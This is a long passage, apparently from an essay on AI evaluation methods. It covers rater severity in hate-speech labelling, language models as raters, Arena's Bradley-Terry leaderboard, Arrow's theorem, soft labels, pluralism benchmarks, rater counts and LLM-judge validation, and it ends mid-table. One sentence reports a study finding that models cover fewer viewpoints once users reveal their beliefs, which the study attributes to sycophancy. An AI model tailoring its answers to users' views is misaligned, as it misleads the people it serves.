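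*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) treats a rater's strictness as a perspective that a researcher can estimate. The scores had a reliability of 0.94, even though Krippendorff's alpha on the original response categories was below 0.5 for every question. Both results can hold because alpha counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, while the scoring model adjusts for it. A severe rater and a lenient one should give different answers, so, as Kennedy and colleagues put it, raters don't need to agree with one another as long as each is consistent.

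But the figure of 0.94 is probably somewhat too high, because it was calculated as if a rater's ten answers were independent. Someone who finds a comment insulting will nearly always find it disrespectful too (the two questions had a correlation of 0.89). The team planned to use a model that allows for this.

### Nine language models as raters

Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B. They built a scale from only the models' answers about 5,990 comments and compared it with the scale built from people's answers. The order of the comments was nearly the same on the two scales, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

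The two scales differed at the severe end. The questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much higher on the models' scale than on the human one, so a comment had to be more extreme before the models agreed with them. Some of this could be an artefact, because more consistent raters produce larger gaps in log-odds, and the models mostly agreed with one another more than people did. But that should have stretched the whole scale, and the milder questions were spaced similarly on both.

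Another possible explanation is that the models read the severe questions more literally than people do, as Sachdeva and Boudol think. For example, one comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment described violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal and only one model did. If Sachdeva and Boudol are right, the models are answering a slightly different question from people, arguably one closer to the wording, and the gap isn't simply a difference in strictness.

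The models also used some of the response categories in a way that made little sense. Thresholds should rise from one category to the next, since "strongly agree" ought to require more than "agree". If a question has three categories with thresholds of −1 and 1, and all the other terms are 0 for a comment, the categories have probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. If the thresholds are in the wrong order, 1 and −1, the probabilities become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The middle category is then not the most likely answer for any comment, so the rater is in effect answering yes or no on a three-point scale.

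The thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide followed no overall order. Yet the models' alpha on the violence question was 0.758, which many researchers would accept as fairly good agreement. Raters can agree closely while all misusing a scale in the same way. Human raters had trouble with these categories too, and the corpus's makers had already merged the five answers to each of the three questions into two.

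Sachdeva and Boudol then fixed the comments and questions at their values on the human scale and estimated only the models' severities and the category thresholds. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they were more likely to choose a more hateful category for the same comment. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and Llama −1.27, so their odds of choosing a more hateful category were about 1.2 and 3.6 times those of a rater with a severity of 0. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (r = 0.52), and so closer to people. Many of these models came from the same few companies, so the 33 results are not fully independent.

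Giving each model a single severity score hid large differences between questions. All the models were more likely to answer yes to the direct question about hate speech than their overall severity predicted, and generally less likely to agree that a comment was dehumanising, violent or genocidal. A company that used only the direct question would conclude that the models were oversensitive, while one that asked only about violence might conclude the opposite.

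Severity also depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers put genocide first and sentiment last, most models became more severe, though the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable. The largest effect was on GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the higher of two categories fell by a factor of 1.84, enough to lower a 50% probability to 35%. Asking the questions one at a time mostly made little difference, but it changed MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03.

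Finally, they tested whether severity changed with the group that a comment targeted. Severity shifted significantly in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. Every model rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than its overall severity predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had a higher threshold and the less capable ones a lower threshold. The shifts are widespread but may be small, because even a small shift can be significant with thousands of comments.

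### What an adjustment for strictness leaves out

A rater's severity also changes with the group a comment targets. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, compared ratings from 4,276 people who had rated both comments about Black people and comments about white people. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing a more hateful category were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white, while for the median white rater the ratio was 0.97. A single severity score per rater can't capture this difference. Severity can also drift over time and needs monitoring, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026).

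A researcher can add a term for each combination of rater and target group, as both studies did, but someone then has to decide whether to use the estimates to adjust the scores. If Black raters notice hostility that others miss, subtracting their extra sensitivity makes the scores worse. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore avoid the word "bias", which suggests that raters have deviated from a true rating.

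The model also can't detect a leaning that all the raters share. If a researcher adds 1 to every comment's hatefulness and 1 to every rater's severity, the two changes cancel and the predicted ratings stay the same. The data therefore can't distinguish tolerant raters reading vicious comments from touchy raters reading milder ones. Severity is relative to the other raters, and in this corpus more than 80% of them were white and all were in the United States. The first version of the work called its scores "debiased", which claims too much, because the adjustment removes differences in strictness within the pool but not the standard the pool shares.

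Disagreement about what the construct means is even harder to adjust for. For example, two raters might score a dry, accurate reply and a warm, vague one when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

| | Dry, accurate reply | Warm, vague reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who wants information | 4 | 2 |
| Rater who wants comfort | 2 | 4 |

Both raters give an average of 3, so there is no difference in strictness to correct. Both replies also average 3, so the model estimates that they are equally helpful, even though neither rater scored them equally. With enough ratings of this kind, fit statistics would reveal a problem, but they wouldn't show which rater was right about helpfulness.

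Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, found signs that raters can differ in more than strictness. Ten people each labelled the same 3,000 comments on immigration as racist or not, and the number they called racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. A model that allowed for more than one scale of racism divided the raters into groups of six and four, and the two groups' scores for the comments had a correlation of only 0.60. Each group contained both strict and lenient raters, so strictness doesn't explain the split. The groups differed most over political comments, where opinion can be hard to separate from hostility. The exact division is tentative because there were only ten raters, all from similar backgrounds. Still, a single score for each comment would have hidden the difference between the groups, even after adjusting for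 strictness.

### Whether a good fit reveals a quantity

Kennedy and colleagues describe their scale as an interval scale, like temperature. Their evidence is that the ratings fit the model, and all ten questions fell within the usual limits for fit. Should we expect the data to fit so well if hatefulness has an order but no amounts, as the quantity objection claims?

In the first version, the researchers excluded 31.6% of the raters and merged response categories until the fit statistics improved. Many of the exclusions had ordinary reasons, such as finishing too fast. But the researchers also removed people whose answers were too erratic for the model, and someone with a different but coherent idea of hate speech can look erratic on this scale. The fit shows that a large group of people can use the questions in the way the model requires, which is an achievement, but it doesn't show that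 everyone who was trying would do so.

A perfect fit wouldn't settle the question either. Define a new score ξ = exp(θ), and write s for exp(δ + λ + τ). The equation becomes

Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁ = ξ ÷ s,

which predicts exactly the same ratings. Comments at 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale are evenly spaced, but on the new one they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4. No rating could favour one spacing over the other. Physicists make similar choices of convention, so this doesn't by itself show that hatefulness has no amounts. It does mean that "equally far apart" is short for "equally far apart in log-odds".

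Those log-odds also depend on the raters' inconsistency. If raters never wavered, each would choose the higher category for every comment above some point and the lower one for every comment below it. Their answers would put the comments in order but wouldn't show how far apart they are. The distances come from how often raters waver, much as Fechner's units of sensation came from how often listeners failed to notice a change. Defending the scale therefore requires assuming that a given amount of wavering represents the same difference in hatefulness everywhere on it, and fit statistics don't test that assumption.

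A more direct test is to change the raters and check whether the distances change. When Sachdeva and Boudol replaced people with language models, the order of the comments stayed largely the same, but the distances between the severe questions grew. The evidence so far supports the ordering of comments much better than the claim that a one-unit gap means the same thing at both ends of the scale.

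## How can a result keep disagreement instead of averaging it away?

The ten people who labelled comments on immigration seemed to hold two different ideas of racism, but an evaluator could still average their answers and publish one score per comment. Most published results for AI models are averages like this. The best known come from Arena, a website where anyone can type a question, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI developer uses the leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluations earn revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

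### From votes to a leaderboard

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength βᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

This is the Rasch equation with a rival model in place of a test question. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers the contest for models that can read images, explains how to fit the equation. Each vote becomes a row of data, with 1 for the model whose reply came first, −1 for the other and 0 for every model that took no part. Logistic regression then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. According to its *FAQ*, Arena chose this method because it is well proven, quick to compute and easy to extend, for instance to adjust for a reply's style.

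Arena converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Claude Fable 5 first in the first week of September 2026, with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. This 2-point lead implies that Fable 5 would win 50.3% of votes between the two. The top ten lay within 15 points, so the first model would beat the tenth only about 52% of the time. Arena now prints each rank with a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow.

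Those intervals measure sampling error in the votes, not disagreement among voters. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which gives it a lead of about 70 points. The scores are the same whether every voter picks A six times out of ten, or 60% of voters always pick A and 40% always pick B. In the second case, a company whose customers resemble the 40% should buy B.

The statistical model also makes assumptions about the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two: the comparisons are an unbiased sample, and a chain of contests connects every pair of AI models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to test another assumption, that one score per AI model is enough to predict every contest. When two versions of the same AI model met, the votes were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores implied. The study attributes this to voters comparing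 near-copies on the few details in which they differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but it matters to a developer who wants to know how often a new version would beat the old one.

### Three groups and no winner

A single score can fail more completely than this. Suppose that voters belong to three groups of equal size.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
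| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each model therefore beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) recounts that the Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, with three voters instead of groups. Perrier's three models, which ranked differently at mathematics, law and programming, form the same cycle.

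Suppose that Arena collects 300 votes on each pair. In the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, each competitor's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. A wins 200 votes against B and 100 against C, for a total of 300 out of 600, and B and C have the same total. Equal scores are the best fit, because the model then predicts 150 wins for each competitor in each contest, or 300 in total. But equal scores imply that voters are evenly split on every pair, when two thirds of them prefer one side. Collecting more votes would only make the evaluator more confident of the tie, and the leaderboard would look the same if every voter had chosen at random.

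No way of giving each model a single score can reproduce these majorities, because three numbers can't form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that only cycles prevent scores from matching the majorities, and that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. An evaluator who has results for every pair can therefore find out whether there are any cycles by checking the models three at a time.

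It isn't clear how common cycles are. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) treated scoring metrics as voters and found no cycles among four models on 253 items. But one model was clearly the best, which makes a cycle less likely, and the result doesn't generalise to larger and more varied sets of models.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule for combining rankings could avoid the paradox. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies his theorem to benchmarks. In terms of raters and models, Arrow's conditions are:

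- The rule must work for any combination of rankings that raters might give.
- If every rater puts A above B, the result must put A above B.
- The order of A and B in the result must depend only on how raters order those two, and not on what they think of C.
- No single rater may dictate the result.

With at least two raters and at least three models, no rule that meets all four conditions always produces a consistent ranking. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) shows that any such rule will, for some set of rankings, produce a cycle through every model, leaving no overall order.

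Bradley-Terry scores always give an order, so they must break one of the conditions, and they break the third. Suppose three of five equal groups rank the models A-B-C and the other two rank them B-C-A. A beats B by three groups to two. But each model faces two rivals in each of the five groups, and B wins seven of its ten comparisons while A wins six of its ten. When every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry scores rank the models by total wins, so B leads. If C's developer withdraws it, A leads, even though no group has changed its ranking of A and B.

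The first condition of Arrow's theorem is that the rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. Real opinions may be more orderly, so the theorem doesn't show that every ranking of contested quality is arbitrary. Suppose three models differ only in how cautious they are, and each rater likes a model less the further it is from their own ideal. Then nobody ranks the middle model last. The pattern in the three-group example, where every model comes last for somebody, therefore can't arise, and majority voting gives a consistent order, apart from ties.

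The theorem also concerns only the order in which raters put the models. If their scores showed how strongly they preferred one model to another, on a scale that meant the same for everybody, an evaluator could add up the scores without breaking any of the other conditions. The many-facet Rasch model is meant to produce such a scale, but the evidence that its units are equal is weak. The theorem also applies only when an evaluator wants one ranking for everybody, so it doesn't apply to one who publishes the three groups' rankings side by side.

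### Scoring against the spread of answers

One way to keep disagreement is to have a system predict a *soft label*, the share of raters who gave each answer, instead of a single right answer. In one dataset, four people rated how sarcastic it was to reply "hi" to someone who had said "hi!", on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the soft label is 50% for 1, 25% for 2 and 25% for 3.

This item comes from the 2025 round of Learning with Disagreements, a competition that Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Its two tasks were to predict the soft label and to predict each rater's answer. Earlier rounds scored soft labels by cross-entropy, which makes a flawless system look worse on divisive items, because a perfect prediction scores 0 when raters are unanimous but 0.69 when they split evenly between two answers. The organisers replaced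 cross-entropy with two distance measures on which a perfect match always scores 0.

For labels without an order, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares. For ordered scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn the predicted shares into the actual ones, with each share multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose one system predicts that every rater will give the reply to Steve a 4, and another predicts that every rater will give it a 6. Both have a Manhattan distance of 2, because no rater chose 4 or 6. Their Wasserstein distances are 2.25 and 4.25, because 4 is closer to the ratings people gave.

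Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table compares the best result on each dataset with two simple strategies, and lower numbers are better.

| Dataset | Best system | Always predicting the commonest pattern | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, scale of 1 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Irony, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, −5 to 5 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
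| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

On irony, the best system's distance of 0.422 means that it misjudged the share of raters who saw irony by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the simple strategy. But each item had only about five raters. If 30% of all possible raters would see irony in a reply, the share in a random sample of five has a standard error of about 20 points, so much of the remaining error may come from sampling noise in the labels.

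Predicting individuals was harder still. The best system got 28.9% of raters' answers about irony wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winning system, which showed a language model examples of each rater's earlier labels. Those examples brought large gains, while details such as age and gender added almost nothing. Another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from knowing raters' nationality and ethnicity. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether these methods would work for new raters.

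### Choosing whose judgement counts

A soft label gives every rater the same weight, so a large group that doesn't know the subject well can outweigh a small one that does. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who builds a classifier decide who should judge. The builder allocates seats on an imaginary jury to people with particular characteristics, and the system fills them at random from the raters who qualify. A statistical model trained on each rater's past labels then predicts how each juror would rate a new comment. The system repeats the draw many times, takes the average rating of each jury, and reports the median of those averages. The builder can also look at how the juries split.

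Suppose that raters score a comment about disabled people for toxicity from 0 to 4, and the platform removes anything that scores 2 or more. The model predicts an average score of 3.2 from disabled raters and 1.6 from everyone else. If disabled people get a tenth of the jury seats, the average is about 1.8 and the comment stays up. If they get half the seats, the average is 2.4 and the comment is removed. A majority vote also has a jury, made up of whoever signed up to rate comments. Gordon and colleagues make the jury's membership an explicit choice that outsiders can challenge. However, the model still predicts the jurors' votes, and the irony results suggest that such predictions can be poor.

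A simpler option is to publish results for each group of raters. In the three-group example, this would show three clear, conflicting preferences instead of a meaningless tie. Studies such as PRISM and DICES recruited varied raters partly for this purpose. However, the results become less precise as the groups get smaller. If 1,000 people vote and half prefer each model, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the whole sample but about 14 for a group of 50. An evaluator who splits the raters by age, ethnicity and country at once will soon be comparing groups of five, and some of those groups will seem to differ just by chance.

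### Three kinds of pluralism

These methods keep disagreement among raters, but developers may also want a model's own answers to reflect disagreement in society, for example when someone asks about gun control. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers in its response (the "Overton window" is the range of views that people consider acceptable in public debate). A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would.

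Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a test of Overton pluralism. If W(x) is the set of reasonable viewpoints on question x, then

coverage = number of viewpoints in W(x) that the reply represents ÷ number of viewpoints in W(x).

To find the viewpoints, the researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own opinion, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' replies represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating of it was at least 4.

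One study found six viewpoints on gun control. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position. A reply that represented only these two viewpoints would score 0.33, because it covers two of the six. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, and gives the same reply 0.66. Which version to use depends on whether leaving out a rare viewpoint is as bad as leaving out a common one.

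The eight models, which date from 2025 or earlier, averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted score. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight replies represented it would raise the score to only 0.687. On the weighted score, every model except DeepSeek V3 did worse than a hypothetical reply that represented only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a viewpoint don't always agree on whether a reply represents it, which makes it harder for a large group to reach the threshold.

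The threshold also reintroduces averaging within each group. If three quarters of a group rate a reply 5 and a quarter rate it 1, the average is 4 and the viewpoint counts as covered, even though a quarter of the group feel entirely unrepresented. A viewpoint can also fail to count when most of the group feel mostly represented, as when 60% give a 4 and 40% give a 3, for an average of 3.6. However, the team found that rankings stayed stable when they changed the threshold.

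Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, take viewpoints from real online discussions instead. They break the discussions into separate claims and check how many a reply covers. They found that coverage falls when users reveal what they believe, which they attribute to sycophancy. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the Overton window a benchmark measures depends on who judges which views are reasonable. Americans on a survey platform would accept a different range of views than members of an online forum.

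Coverage scores also depend on which model does the checking. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods for making replies more pluralistic. One of the scores for an older method, Modular Pluralism, was 31.4 with one checking model and 60.3 with another. The study's own method came out ahead with both, so the choice of checking model affected the scores more than the ranking.

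*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests steerability with 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities. A model has to answer multiple-choice questions as members of a given community would. The best of 13 models chose the expected answer about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for human experts. Some of the expected answers may be debatable, since even the experts didn't always choose them.

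Tests of distributional pluralism depend heavily on how the tester asks for answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' answers with those of people in the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Models that estimated a group's whole distribution directly scored between 0.011 and 0.023, and those that gave one answer at a time scored between 0.056 and 0.090. A model may therefore be able to estimate accurately how opinion divides even if its own answers don't divide that way. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) used political polls and *Family Feud*, a game show about guessing the most popular answers to a survey. It found that models can learn to match people's answers on new questions from a familiar domain, though imperfectly.

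A model can't fully achieve all three kinds of pluralism at once. If it answers the gun control question with one viewpoint at a time, in proportion to public opinion, each reply covers one of the six viewpoints and scores 0.17 for Overton coverage. If it lists all six every time, it scores 1 for coverage, but its answers no longer vary as people's do. Anyone reporting a pluralism score therefore needs to specify which kind it measures. *VITAL* (2025) reports the three separately for health questions and finds that plain prompting generally did better than Modular Pluralism.

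### How many raters are enough

All of these methods need more ratings per item than the one to five that evaluators typically collect for a majority vote. If 60% of people would find a reply harmful, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will still call it harmless about 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 will do so about 15% of the time.

For an average score, there is a standard way to calculate the number of raters. If ρ₁ is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same items, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters as

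ρₖ = kρ₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁).

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively models draw, uses this formula to choose the number of raters per drawing. In an earlier set of drawings, the correlation between two raters' creativity scores was 0.39, so an average of eight raters has a reliability of 0.84, and five raters would be enough to reach the benchmark's target of 0.75. Its own pilot of 30 drawings left the correlation uncertain, so *PainterBench* assumes the lowest plausible value and uses 12 raters. But the formula treats differences between raters as noise around a shared value, so it shows how stable the average is, not how many raters are needed to describe a real division of opinion.

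In Homan, Korn and colleagues' *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated large pools of raters based on real datasets. They also simulated one model that answered as the raters did and another that was slightly off, then checked how many ratings a test needed to tell the two models apart. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, a test based on the average rating needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total.

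Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a more encouraging figure, finding that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric for every dataset they tried. The best way to divide those ratings between raters and items depended on the metric. When the metric compared majority votes, one or two raters per item and as many items as possible usually worked best. When it compared the full spread of answers, the best designs had dozens or hundreds of raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this choice to reviewing a restaurant: 1,000 people can each try one meal, or 20 people can all try the same 50.

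The figure of 1,000 is optimistic for most practical purposes. In those simulations, noise made up 30% of the worse model's answer probabilities, which is a large difference between two models. Some of the designs that needed the fewest ratings also used very few items. For the DICES conversations, the best design used 500 ratings, with 80 raters per conversation, so it covered only about six conversations. Six may be enough to detect noise spread evenly across a model's answers, but a real model may go wrong only on certain subjects, and six conversations could easily miss them.

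The simulations also treated every rating as independent, but in practice a strict rater is strict about every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by tracking raters or the batches they worked on.

| Data and type of comparison | Ratings needed if raters aren't tracked | Ratings needed if they are |
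|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, majority vote | 500 (1 per item) | 2,500 (1 per item) |
| Toxic comments, spread of answers | 500 (9 per item) | 1,000 (20 per item) |
| DICES conversations, spread of answers | 1,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |

These figures again assume that 30% of the worse model's answers were altered. When 20% were altered, comparing majority votes on the DICES conversations gave no significant result even with 50,000 ratings. With three raters per item, a small gap between two good models may well be due to chance.

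### Prejudice, mixed groups and the need to decide

A result that keeps every rater's answer also keeps the prejudiced ones. Suppose that 30 out of 100 raters see nothing wrong with a comment that compares immigrants to vermin. The soft label is then 30% "harmless", and a system that confidently calls the comment hateful loses points. Defenders of soft labels can answer that recording an opinion isn't endorsing it. A majority vote doesn't protect against prejudice either, because a prejudice that most raters share becomes the whole label. These are fair points, but they justify publishing the distribution more than using it as the target that systems should match. A platform that wants to leave out some judgements has to say which ones, as it would when choosing a jury.

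Overton pluralism filters out unreasonable answers. But the *Roadmap*'s definition, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote, counts an answer as reasonable if inconclusive evidence supports it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it, so a popular prejudice can qualify. Excluding that prejudice requires a moral argument, which adding more raters can't provide.

Another objection is that reporting by group replaces one misleading average with several. In PluriHarms, raters' traits explained very little of how they judged harmful requests. A jury seat for "a Latino woman" could likewise go to people who disagree about nearly everything. Similarly, *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that naming a demographic group in the prompt didn't consistently bring a language model's answers closer to that group's, whereas calibrating them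 against real survey answers usually did. Evaluators can instead group people by opinion, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did, or model each rater individually. Neither method replaces demographic results, though, because a company may have a legal or moral duty to know whether its product treats disabled customers worse, however varied their opinions are.

The way a company reduces a distribution of ratings to a decision can change the decision. This answers the most practical objection to keeping the distribution, which is that it may seem pointless when the company must eventually either release a model or not. For example, suppose that raters judge replies from two models, and one tenth of the raters belong to a minority group.

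| Share of replies judged harmful | Majority group | Minority group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 1% | 40% | 4.9% |

A company that wants the lowest overall rate will choose B, while one that wants no group to face a high rate will choose A. If the evaluator publishes only the last column, nobody can apply the second rule or notice that the company has applied the first. The company could announce its rule before it sees the results, for instance that it won't release a model if any group judges more than 15% of the replies harmful. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when there are at least three options, and the company is choosing between two: releasing the model or holding it back. The company would still have to explain why it chose 15% and which groups it counted.

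## Can a language model stand in for human judges?

A company that wants to know how each group of its users would rate a model may need thousands of human ratings, and will need them again for the next version. A judge model can score the same replies much faster and more cheaply, but the company then has to show that those scores are a fair substitute for human ratings.

To test whether a language model can stand in for human judges, evaluators usually pool people's ratings of a sample of outputs into gold labels, such as majority answers or median scores. They then report how often the model matches the labels, or use a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's κ or Krippendorff's alpha. If the model agrees with the labels as closely as people agree with one another, the evaluators conclude that it can replace people.

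This works well when each item has one right answer, such as whether a summary gives the correct date. For toxicity or helpfulness, it can lead an evaluator to choose the worse of two judges, or to believe that a judge outperforms people when it doesn't.

### When a rater accepts both answers

A rater may see the comment "you people never learn" without knowing who wrote it or to whom. It could be an insult to an ethnic group or a joke among fans of a losing football team, so the rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable. Most rating tasks make the rater pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *forced choice* and compares it with asking raters to tick every answer they find reasonable, which produces a *response set*. With two answers, there are three possible response sets: only "toxic", only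 "not toxic", or both.

Besides mistakes and lasting differences between raters, Guerdan and colleagues allow for a third source of variation, the way people choose when they have to drop an answer they accept. For a single item, they write

O = F(Eθ).

Here θ lists the share of raters who would settle on each response set after careful thought, E contains the probabilities of ticking the wrong set, and F contains the probabilities of choosing each single answer from a given set. O is the split of answers that the evaluator sees.

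Suppose that 30% of raters accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both, and that nobody makes a mistake. If a fraction f of the undecided raters choose "toxic" when they have to pick, then

share answering "toxic" = 0.30 + 0.40f.

The result is 30% if all the undecided raters choose "not toxic" and 70% if they all choose "toxic". A majority vote would give opposite gold labels in the two cases, although the raters' views of the comment are the same in both. Even a reminder in the instructions that missed insults can hurt people might change f.

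Raters' mistakes change the range of possible forced-choice results. If a quarter of the undecided raters overlook the insulting reading, 10% of all raters move from "both" to "not toxic", and the range becomes 30% to 60%.

An evaluator also can't recover the raters' response sets from their forced choices, because infinitely many combinations of response sets fit the same choices. For example, a result of 50% "toxic" could come from this group if its undecided raters split evenly, or from a group with no undecided raters in which half accept only "toxic" and half accept only "not toxic".

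### Choosing the wrong judge

Now suppose the undecided raters all choose "not toxic" and the evaluator is comparing two judge models. Each model's answers vary between runs, so the evaluator asks each one about the comment many times.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Answers "toxic" if forced | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
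| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge B matches the human forced choices exactly, so standard validation selects it. But judge A's response set for the comment matches people's, and it differs from them only in which answer it picks when both seem reasonable. If a platform removes comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, it would remove this comment based on people's response sets or judge A's, but keep it based on judge B's.

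Guerdan and colleagues looked for this problem in real tasks. In the first version of their study, five commercial language models rated toxicity in the public Civil Comments dataset. The judge that standard validation selected performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. In the final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), which covers 11 tasks and nine models, the largest loss was 31%. They measured performance by how useful the verdicts would be, for example for filtering out the same outputs people would, or for accurately estimating the share of outputs with some property.

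In one task, models judged whether summaries were fluent. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best on a common measure of how closely the judges' forced choices matched people's, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Using that measure to pick GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate. The judges also differed widely in how they chose when they found both answers acceptable. When a judge had to choose and answered "not fluent", the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53%, depending on the model.

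These losses partly depend on assumptions. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers didn't know how many raters would have accepted both answers and tried a range of values based on the judge models' behaviour. They also assumed that undecided raters all choose in the same way, though a nervous moderator and a relaxed one may choose differently. The experiments show that the usual procedure can go badly wrong under plausible conditions, but not how often it does.

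The easiest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option, or a "tie" when raters compare two replies. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can ask for response sets and compare the share of people who accept each answer with the share of runs in which the judge accepts it. An evaluator who already has thousands of forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample and use them to estimate how undecided raters choose. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as complete information.

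Response sets also lose information, because they don't record which reading a rater finds more likely. A rater may tick both options despite thinking the innocent reading much more likely, and a forced choice would record that leaning. A platform that wants to remove only the comments people consider toxic on balance might reasonably prefer forced choices. The evaluator has to decide whether the platform cares about which way people lean or about what they could reasonably object to, and then validate the judge on the same question.

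### Judges that seem to outperform people

Pooled labels can also make a judge model look better than it is. Suppose any two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, and their differences are random. One rater's scores will then correlate at about 0.65 with the average of five other raters, because averaging removes much of the noise. A judge model that is only as good as an ordinary rater will also score about 0.65 against that average. An evaluator who compares this with the 0.5 between two people will wrongly conclude that the judge is better than a person.

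*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in three published benchmarks of software work. People had scored code summaries, code readability, and commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to a change). For each benchmark, the paper used the judge that the original study had found best. It then compared each human rater with the median of the other raters, which gave people the same advantage as the judge. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for four of the nine comparisons.

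| What people scored | Between people | One person and the median of the others | Judge and the median of all |
|---|---|---|---|
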